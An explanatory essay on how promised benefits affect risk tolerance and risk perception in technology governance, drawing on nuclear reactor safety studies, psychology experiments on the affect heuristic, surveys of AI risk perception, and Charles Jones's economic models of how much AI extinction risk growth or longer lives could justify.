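# How large anticipated benefits shape risk tolerance in technology governance

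## What does it mean to accept a risk for the sake of a benefit?

Governments, companies and research bodies regularly permit a technology that could do great harm because they expect it to do more good. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of a severe reactor accident. Such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission polled experts and put the chance of one at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. It went ahead with its reactor programme because it expected cheap and plentiful electricity.

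The commission may have judged the odds correctly and concluded that the electricity was worth the risk. Or officials may have found one in a million easy to believe because they wanted the electricity. Both cases end in a licence and look the same from outside, so we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

### Risk, tolerance and expected value

"Risk" has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Multiplying gives the same result for one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. The difference between them matters for disasters, so it is safer to keep probability and severity separate. A *risk estimate* is the probability and size of harm that a decision-maker believes an activity carries, and it can be factually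 wrong. *Risk tolerance* is the decision-maker's choice of the highest probability of a given harm to accept for a given benefit. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm to very many people at once. Its extreme case is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The *expected value* of a decision is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By the commission's figures, leaving property damage aside, a one-in-a-million chance of 3,400 deaths is an expected loss of 0.0034 lives per reactor per year. A hundred reactors running for forty years make 4,000 reactor-years, with an expected loss of about 14 lives. If, for illustration, each reactor replaced a coal plant whose smoke would have killed one person a year, the reactors would prevent 4,000 deaths and cause an expected 14.

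Let B be the benefit per reactor-year, L the loss if the accident happens, and p the accident's probability. Going ahead has positive expected value if p × L is less than B, so the highest tolerable probability is B/L. Here that is 1 in 3,400 per reactor per year, roughly 300 times the commission's estimate.

How reassuring that margin is depends on p. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only textbook cases with dice and coins are clearly decisions under risk. The failure rate of a well-tried component is close to a known probability, but the commission's figure was not, because it was an expert guess about a new type of machine. If the true probability had been one in ten thousand, the expected loss over 4,000 reactor-years would have been 1,360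 lives, and the chance of at least one such accident would have been about one in three.

Expected value is also not the only defensible rule. It favors a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths over a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death, because 0.0005 expected deaths is fewer than 0.001. Many thoughtful people would rather avoid the bigger disaster. A regulator who shared their caution would set the tolerance below B/L, though it would normally still rise with B.

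Organisations seldom write their tolerance down in this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of companies building the most advanced AI systems, gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds (levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards) and do not state how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still has one, but outsiders can only infer it from what the company releases.

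### Three effects of a promised benefit

A promised benefit can raise the risk that people tolerate, lower the risk that they perceive, or change who examines the risk and how closely.

Tolerating more risk for a larger benefit can be entirely rational. The tolerable probability is B/L, so doubling the benefit B doubles it. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives the example of a driver who accepts extra danger when overtaking a slow car because doing so brings a compensating benefit. Officials sometimes make this kind of argument publicly. In *Dangerous flu virus research a risk worth taking*, Fauci, Nabel and Collins wrote about a bird flu virus that kills most of the few people it infects. They conceded in the title that the research was dangerous and asserted that the risk was worth taking. A reader can challenge such a claim by disputing the size of the benefit or the danger. If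 promoters inflate B, the tolerance will be too high even when everyone estimates the risk correctly.

A larger benefit B should not change the perceived risk, because the probability of harm p does not depend on B. Whether a reactor's cooling fails depends on pumps, pipes and operators, and the prospect of cheap electricity makes none of them more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the optimist, who gives bad outcomes a lower probability than the most plausible one, from the risk-seeker, who may see the odds accurately and gamble anyway. A large prize can justify gambling but not optimism. However, people prone to what psychologists call the affect heuristic judge risks and benefits from one overall feeling, so what seems good also seems safe. A lower estimate of the risk needs separate support, such as test results, operating experience or a better valve. If the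 technology also reduces a different danger, as a vaccine does, that reduction counts as part of B.

Changes in scrutiny are harder to judge. A government that expects great benefits from a technology may put its promoters in charge of inspecting it, shorten the review, or consult fewer outsiders. A faster review can be justified, because if a drug works, some patients who could have been saved die during each month of review. But reviewers are likely to find less in a shorter review. Whoever orders one should explain what harm the delay would have caused, and the resulting estimate of risk should have a wider margin of error.

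The stakes can also properly affect how much evidence of danger a regulator needs before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine. A false alarm delays a flight, while a missed defect may bring down the aircraft, so it makes sense to ground the plane on a suspicion that falls short of scientific proof. Where a false alarm would mean losing a cure or a clean source of power, a regulator may reasonably want stronger evidence before imposing a ban. In both cases, the stakes affect how the regulator should act on the evidence, but not what the evidence shows.

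*Distortion* occurs when a promised benefit changes a safety judgement in a way that the evidence on risk and benefit does not justify. It differs from *benefit framing*, which means presenting a safety decision mainly in terms of the technology's expected benefits. Framing may make distortion more likely, but a decision framed this way can still be correct.

### Safety alone, or safety weighed against benefit

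One way to keep a promised benefit from influencing a safety judgement is to forbid regulators from considering it. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing industrial gas, a US federal appeals court barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level of risk. President Reagan's Executive Order 12,291 of 1981, by contrast, required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of significant regulations. Fischhoff observes that the court's rule leaves out what society might gain from cheaper operation, while the order's totals leave out who gains and who bears the costs.

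A safety-only rule is attractive because it settles the political question once, after which technical staff can enforce it mechanically and no promoter can bargain over it. Such a rule might require that someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years face no more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. Fischhoff objects that this cap treats a middle-aged worker who chose a house by the gate for the cheap rent and easy commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. The EPA ran into the same difficulty when it surveyed the risk standards of government and independent bodies after the ruling. It found no single level that would be acceptable in every case, and it listed considerations that ought to count, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people take the risk voluntarily, what advantages the activity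 brings and what the alternatives are.

The standard way to balance risks against benefits, as Shrader-Frechette (2005) describes it in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, is to list every risk, cost and benefit of a policy, convert them into money, and add them up. For a waxy, carcinogenic coating that keeps vegetables fresh, analysts would weigh cancers among workers and the price of labour and materials against reduced spoilage. Critics reply that some things have no price, that what people will pay to avoid a hazard depends on how rich they are, and that a net benefit can conceal an unjust distribution. She grants much of this, but answers that the critics offer no better way to choose when resources are finite, and that analysts can weight the sums to reflect other values, even assigning minus infinity to the violation of a right. She thinks the real problem is practitioners who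 present a value-laden calculation as objective. Her defence of the arithmetic is persuasive, but it places a heavy burden on the people who do the sums and on those able to contest them.

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) made an early comparison of three ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable: trusting professional judgement, judging new risks by those society has tolerated before, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They found none of them sufficient alone. They also argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option has its own risks, benefits and alternatives.

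### Five checks for distortion

This literature supports five checks on any decision to run a risk for the sake of a benefit:

1. Did people with no stake in the benefit estimate the risk?
2. If the estimate fell, did new evidence lower it?
3. Did the decision-makers compare the benefit with what safer alternatives offer?
4. Did they publish unwelcome evidence?
5. Did the people exposed to the risk share the benefit and have a say?

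A bad answer is a warning and does not by itself show that the decision was wrong.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives the clearest reason for wanting disinterested estimates. It sorts everyone concerned into the exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. Someone who both decides and stands to gain is an obvious candidate. The bird flu article is a mild instance. According to Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma*, the people who wrote it directed the National Institutes of Health, its infectious-disease institute and that institute's vaccine centre. People in such posts often know the subject best, so their stake does not refute their estimate, but it is a reason to get a second one. Shrader-Frechette recommends rival analyses by groups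 with different ethical and methodological assumptions, and reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have used them successfully. A stake can also favour caution, since a regulator whom the public blames for accidents, but never for cures that failed to arrive, has a motive to overestimate the risk.

The check on new evidence follows from B not being part of p. Estimates should change when the facts do, in either direction. In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission asked it to update the 1957 accident study. The update estimated worse consequences because, as the American Nuclear Society explains, power reactors had grown and produced more fission products. An estimate deserves suspicion if it falls when a programme needs approval, or rises after a public scare, without new facts to explain the change.

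Alternatives matter because a risk can be justified only by the benefit it adds beyond what they offer. If a different plant with negligible accident risk would save 0.9 lives a year, the reactor in the earlier example, which saves one, adds only 0.1. Its tolerable accident probability then falls from 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 34,000. But the choice of alternative can be abused. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes AI developers who assess "marginal risk", the risk a system adds relative to some baseline, but have no common baseline. Some use competitors' models, which can make a dangerous system look safe because a rival's is no safer.

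Publication matters most for evidence that falls short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical new substance whose toxicity tests are inconclusive but give scientific grounds for suspicion. Textbook writers can wait for firmer evidence, but a regulator may need to act on the suspicion, and cannot if the laboratory does not publish the results. Fischhoff and colleagues accordingly made openness to evaluation one of their criteria for a good decision method. In some fields publication is itself hazardous, as with instructions for making a virus spread more easily, and it is fairer to ask whether independent reviewers saw the evidence.

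The last check rests on Fischhoff's central principle that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, not that they actually do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases a similar position on reciprocity. One person may expose another to the danger of her driving because the other may do the same to her, and an imposed risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. Giving people a say is difficult, because a veto for every citizen would stop all traffic and nobody has time to study every technology. Fischhoff suggests panels of ordinary citizens, closer to juries than to opinion polls, who would work out general standards for the trade-offs they find acceptable. He would also disregard unreasonable fear,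 which he identifies by a willingness to take a greater risk to avoid a smaller one, such as risking malnutrition to avoid food with minimal traces of pesticide.

All five checks concern how people reached a decision and what they knew at the time, not how things turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that must carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless engineers reinforce it. The engineers leave it as it is, and the load crosses safely. Few people would call that a good decision. By the same reasoning, an accident does not prove that the people who accepted a small, well-estimated risk chose badly. A long record without accidents can also mislead. If the odds of the 1957 accident really were one in a million per reactor-year, 4,000 reactor-years would almost certainly pass without one. But if the odds were a hundred times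 worse, the same period would still pass without one about two times in three.

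## Do promised benefits change the risks people accept, or the risks they see?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from public records how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. Economists call his approach *revealed preference*, because it treats what people have put up with as evidence of what they find acceptable. Starr measured an activity's risk by deaths per hour of exposure. He measured its benefit by what participants spent on it or, where people had little choice about exposure, by what it added to their incomes. Then he looked for a pattern across activities as different as coal mining, air travel and electricity supply.

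Chauncey Starr found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, "real or imagined", as Otway and Cohen report in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). He also concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that they judge other risks against the chance of dying from disease.

Suppose people accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death from a technology worth $100 a year to each of them. By the cube rule, they would accept eight in a million from a technology worth $200, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8, and one in a thousand from a technology worth $1,000. Under the expected-value rule, ten times the benefit justifies only ten times the risk. If Starr was right, a promoter who made a technology look ten times as useful as it was could get people to accept a thousand times the risk they otherwise would.

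### How the cube rule fared

In a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got a different exponent each time.

| Data | Starr's exponent | Exponent found by Otway and Cohen | Effect of doubling the benefit, on the new exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining wages | 3 | about 1 | risk doubles |
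| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | risk rises 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | risk rises 64 times |

For mining, Starr had compared accident rates with total wages, which include what a miner would earn even in a perfectly safe pit. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average 1967 pay for the work itself, and found that the remaining extra pay for danger rose in direct proportion to the risk. They also noticed that larger coal mines generally paid more and had fewer accidents, the reverse of what the rule predicts. Connolly and Mazur, whose 1971 analysis they cite, added other mining industries and more American states, and saw no justification for inferring any relationship.

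The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. With only the other three points, a change in any one can shift the exponent substantially. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen based their estimate on the industry's output and got about $100, but did not insist that either figure was correct. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand.

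The 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is no more secure. The refitted curves cross, so the size of the gap depends on the level of benefit, and at one level there is no gap. Otway and Cohen accepted that people tolerate more risk when they can control or avoid it, but they were less convinced that society uses the death rate from disease as a yardstick for acceptable risk. Starr had inferred this from car travel, which spread as its death rate fell to about that of disease. But disposable incomes roughly quadrupled while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars.

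Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly criticised readers who treated his curves as laws of behaviour. Even with better data, another objection would remain, because people can live with a risk without agreeing to it. Engelmann and Renn, in *On the Methodology of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Risk Perception*, argue that past risks could set a standard only if people had known the exact risk in advance, adopted each innovation by a rational decision, and consented as a society. History does not meet those conditions. A regulator who infers consent from the records may also preserve old mistakes. If a promise once led people to underestimate a danger, the risk they ran as a result would now count as acceptable.

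### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people this question directly instead of inferring the answer from records. They asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, to consider 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power.

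Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey in *What makes risk acceptable?* Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society, ignoring its risks, while others rated the risk of dying from it, ignoring its benefits. Each gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scaled the rest from there. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, could acceptably be higher, or was too high, and if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get the acceptable risk. For instance, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 6.3.

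The 1978 participants tended to accept more risk where they saw more benefit. The correlation, on a scale where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect one, was 0.42 among those who rated risks first and 0.31 among those who rated benefits first. Squaring these figures shows that benefit accounted for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk. Participants also considered how dreaded and how unfamiliar a hazard was. Perceived benefit had little systematic relation to perceived risk, which suggests that benefits changed how much risk people would accept but not how much they saw. The survey also undermined Starr's premise, because participants said an existing risk was too high in half of their judgements.

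Even that modest link between benefit and tolerance did not reappear when Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed 75 Americans online in 2013. The participants ranked the items' risks and benefits in almost the same order as the League members had, but the correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were −0.12 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average they wanted them hardly any safer.

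Both surveys averaged the ratings for each item, so the small number of items limits their precision however many people took part. *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022) contains the peer reviews of a planned replication with 14 items. One reviewer, Toby Wise, calculated that such a study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.68 or more. With 30 items, a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily appear in one survey and not in the next. The 2013 result therefore doesn't show that people ignore benefits when they decide what to tolerate, but the surveys offer only weak evidence that people take benefits into account.

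### When a benefit lowers the perceived risk

A simple model that Fox-Glassman and Weber describe helps to separate tolerance from perception:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

Here b is how strongly a person dislikes risk. Suppose a person with b = 1 scores a technology 5 for benefit and 4 for risk, for a total of 1. A promise of cheaper power raises the benefit score to 7 and the total to 3. If the promise is sound, that increase is legitimate. But if the promise also makes the technology seem safer, and the risk score drops to 3, the total rises to 4. The person has then counted the benefit twice, once as a benefit and once as an undemonstrated reduction in risk.

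Psychologists have good evidence that people often see less risk in activities they consider more beneficial. Actual risk and benefit probably rise together, since societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on whether a person liked the activity. People judged activities they liked to be high in benefit and low in risk, and activities they disliked to be the reverse. This pattern would be expected if people judged both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about the activity, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

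Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, list the 1978 survey among the studies that found the inverse relation, although that survey reported little connection between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The survey may have missed the relation because different people rated the risks and the benefits, and the researchers compared averages. If one person thinks nuclear power is beneficial and safe while a neighbour thinks it is useless and deadly, averaging their ratings hides the inverse relation in each person's views. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had all 382 participants rate both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities. They found a very strong inverse relation in the data for individuals.

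Risk and benefit ratings could be negatively correlated even if people think carefully about both. Someone asked how risky a car is, for example, may subtract its usefulness and report the net figure. Finucane and colleagues tested this explanation by hurrying people, reasoning that they would then analyze less and rely more on feeling. In their first experiment, 54 students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items on seven-point scales, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation across students between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power plants, it was −0.30 and −0.07. Correlations within each student's own ratings were also stronger under time pressure, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.33, but that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

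Their second experiment is closer to the case of a promised benefit. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student was randomly assigned to one of four groups, whose passages described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. Students in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power needs no imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity almost without limit, but read nothing about accidents or radiation. Anyone who judged risk and benefit separately would have had little reason to change their risk rating.

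On average, the students judged all three technologies less risky after reading the high-benefit passages. Passages about risk also changed the benefits they saw, which rose when the passage described low risk and fell when it described high risk. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the passage did not discuss benefits.

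Individual students varied widely. In half of the trials, the student's rating of whatever the passage described moved in the intended direction. In those trials, the student's other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows a tendency across a group and can't predict how one official would respond to a brochure.

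In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using methods registered in advance. As in the original, the high-benefit passages lowered judged risk, here by an average of 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. The low-benefit passages lowered judged benefit, as intended, but did not raise judged risk. In the original experiment, the only two exceptions to the predicted pattern also came from low-benefit passages.

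Information about risk changed judged benefit more than information about benefit changed judged risk. Passages describing high risks lowered judged benefit by about 1.01 points, and passages describing low risks raised it by 0.74. The same habit of mind can therefore make people too cautious. A frightening report about a technology may lead them to undervalue its benefits, even if nothing in the report is about benefits.

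Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their replication nor the original shows that feeling causes the change. Some participants may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Others may infer that nuclear power is tolerably safe because the high-benefit passage mentioned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity. Such wide use would be weak evidence about the risk. The remedy depends on the explanation, because time to reflect might correct a gut feeling, while correcting a mistaken inference requires better information about safety. In either case, a risk estimate that falls after a description of benefits alone is suspect under the second of the five checks, which is whether new evidence lowered the estimate.

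### Experts, the public and AI

Regulators rely on experts, so it matters whether experts' judgements show the same pattern. For familiar hazards, experts' risk ratings closely follow statistical estimates of yearly deaths, while laypeople's often do not. New technologies have no such statistics, so experts have less to base their ratings on.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a pool of 71, which ranged from AI that makes medical diagnoses to AI that decides legal cases. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. In the model above, the two groups differed in perceived benefit, perceived risk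 and b.

The affect heuristic would lead experts who like AI to see higher benefits and lower risks. But expertise could produce the same pattern if laypeople exaggerate the dangers and overlook the uses. So could self-selection, because people who expect AI to be useful and safe are more likely to make a career of it. Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which differences in both values and knowledge contributed to the gap in perceived risk. None of this shows whether a promised benefit *causes* experts to lower their risk estimates. Testing that would take an experiment like the one in Oregon, with experts as participants.

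Experts and the public can differ without either side having made a mistake. Engelmann and Renn observe that people who live near a power station may need little of its electricity but bear most of its indirect disadvantages. These residents can reasonably oppose a plant that benefits society as a whole. They may object because their share of the benefits and harms is different, even if they agree with experts about the odds of an accident.

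Other surveys show how closely people's opinion of AI follows their ratings of its risks and benefits. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in the overall value that people assigned to 71 statements about AI's future. Benefit had a greater weight (0.71) than risk (−0.50), and the perceived likelihood of a development was not significantly related to its value. This close fit could mean that people weigh risks against benefits very consistently, or that all three ratings reflect one general attitude. Polls that ask whether AI is developing too fast are similarly ambiguous, since people who answer "too fast" may think the risk is high or have a low tolerance for it.

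*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on robots that work alongside people in factories. Participants saw either a positive or a negative media portrayal, which shifted their ratings of risk, benefit and overall value. The portrayal also changed how they combined the ratings. Those who saw the positive one gave less weight to both perceived risk (−0.52, against −0.69 after the negative one) and perceived benefit (0.45, against 0.63). This suggests that benefit framing can affect risk estimates and the trade-off at the same time. But the result is harder to interpret than that of the Oregon experiment, because a portrayal that is positive or negative as a whole does not isolate information about benefits.

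Some evidence also suggests that a single overall feeling does not determine both the benefits and the risks people see. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer medical questions, looked for personal characteristics that predict perceived benefits and perceived risks. People who had used AI chatbots saw more benefit than those who had not, and so did people with more trust in institutions. Better-educated people and those on the political left saw more risk. If each person relied on one overall feeling, whatever raised perceived benefit should usually lower perceived risk. The study largely did not find this pattern, so people can evidently regard a medical chatbot as useful and still worry about it.

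### From the laboratory to the regulator

The Oregon experiment and its replication show that a description of benefits can lower people's ratings of a risk without giving any direct evidence about safety. They cannot show how much such a description would change a regulator's estimate. A fall of 0.62 points on a ten-point scale cannot be converted into a probability, and could mean that the perceived chance of an accident halved or barely changed. The researchers also had no correct answer to compare with the ratings. If the participants began by overestimating the danger of nuclear power, the passage about its benefits may have brought some of them closer to the truth, though for a bad reason.

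Regulators also work under different conditions from the people in these studies. The students and online volunteers read a paragraph, answered from general impressions, and faced no consequences if they were wrong. A regulator may have months, test data, specialist staff, and critics ready to challenge a mistake, all of which should weaken the influence of a first impression. The time-pressure experiment supports that expectation, since the inverse relation was much weaker among students without a time limit. By the same reasoning, officials are most likely to be influenced by first impressions when deadlines are short or data are scarce, as they were for the 1957 reactor estimate.

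Regulators also face pressures that are absent from laboratory studies. A promised benefit can bring budgets, careers and political support, which might lower an official's stated estimate of the risk without changing their private belief. Fear of blame for an accident pushes in the other direction. Selection effects can also inflate estimates of the benefit, even when emotion plays no part.

An investigator needs dated risk estimates, and the evidence behind each one, to establish that a real agency lowered an estimate without good reason. Psychological research can help explain why an agency would do this, but it can't establish that one did.

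## How large a chance of catastrophe can expected benefits justify?

Even with an accurate estimate of the risk, how much risk a benefit can justify depends on what the benefit is and who receives it. In the reactor example, the benefit and the loss were both measured in lives, so dividing one by the other was easy. The expected benefits of most technologies are mainly money, comfort or growth, and weighing these against deaths requires a common unit.

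### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually convert between money and deaths with the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure values small risks, not the life of a particular person, and few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

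In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, a typical US figure. That is $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

For small risks, a regulator can rely on this exchange rate alone. A technology worth $400 a year to each person would justify a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 25,000, because $400 divided by $10 million is 0.00004. But a technology that multiplied incomes would change the rate. Under the assumption of *diminishing marginal utility*, each extra dollar adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, so they will give up more dollars for a year of life.

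### When to stop using a technology that might kill everyone

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but carries a yearly probability δ of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, it then consumes at the new level permanently.

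If consumption starts at c₀, it reaches c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the well-being that a person gets from consumption c, with death counting as zero. Expected well-being is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

A little more use has a cost of δ × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It has a benefit of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Dividing both by c × u′(c) expresses them as fractions of a year's consumption. The benefit becomes g, and the cost becomes δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. People should therefore keep using the technology until

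v(c) = g / δ

Americans today have a v of about 6. If the AI delivers 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so the AI is worth using. At a 2% yearly risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and the AI should not be used. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The growth rate is deliberately generous, since the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

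At a 1% risk, people should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ), and a higher gamma means a faster loss.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises slowly. Moving it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of 10% growth. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is 67%. Following the rule therefore means accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption if humanity survives.

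With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, well-being is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life is v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Utility | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Gain in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
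| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

Under logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% reduces the recommended period of use from forty years to zero, and hardly anyone could estimate such a risk to within a factor of two. The choice of gamma matters nearly as much. Gamma describes how people value wealth, so safety engineers could agree about everything within their expertise and still not know how long the technology should be used.

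The highest risk the rule allows also differs between rich and poor. With γ = 2, an average American should reject any yearly risk above 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and should accept up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice as much has a v of 13 and should reject anything above 0.8%. Jones concludes that poorer people would generally be more willing to gamble, because they have more to gain from higher consumption.

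Small risks also add up when people accept them repeatedly, as the one-in-three figure shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a number to each new AI model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases, so the limit has to apply to the combined risk of the whole programme.

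### Why cures justify more risk than growth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, facing one immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it. He adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date and gives later years less weight. With γ = 2, his assumptions make the total

U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and g is growth. The 0.01 is the discount on the future after allowing for births. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so U is 350 − 25 = 325. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if its U, multiplied by the chance of survival, is more than 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/U.

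| What the AI delivers | Death rate | Growth | U | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 1% | 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 1% | infinite | 350 | 7.1% |
| Longer lives | 0.5% | 2% | 438 | 26% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 0.5% | 10% | 458 | 29.0% |

Jones's formula also gives a result for longer lives alone, though he does not report it. Growth can only shrink the second term, which starts at just 25, while halving the death rate raises the first term from 350 to 467. People who are already fairly well off gain little from more consumption but a great deal from living longer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units because both change an individual's chance of dying.

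Under the formula, a modest medical benefit can also justify as much risk as a very large economic one. Cutting the death rate by a tenth, with no extra growth, justifies a risk of about 5.2%, while raising growth fivefold justifies 4.9%.

Even unlimited consumption justifies surprisingly little risk. Raising well-being from 6 to its ceiling of 7 would justify a one-in-seven chance of death if the alternative were to stay at 6. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which reduces the justifiable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. This calculation applies the third of the five checks, the comparison with safer alternatives.

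These results depend on well-being levelling off as people get richer. With nearly logarithmic utility, growth alone justifies a 35% risk of extinction, and growth combined with halved mortality justifies 57%. If gamma is 1 or less, the prospect of unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

The medical benefit in his example is also extreme. A constant annual death rate of 0.5% means a life expectancy of 200 years, twice the 100 years he assumes without AI. The model also compares adopting the AI with never adopting it, so every year of life the AI adds counts as a benefit, even if slower or safer research would eventually have found the same treatments.

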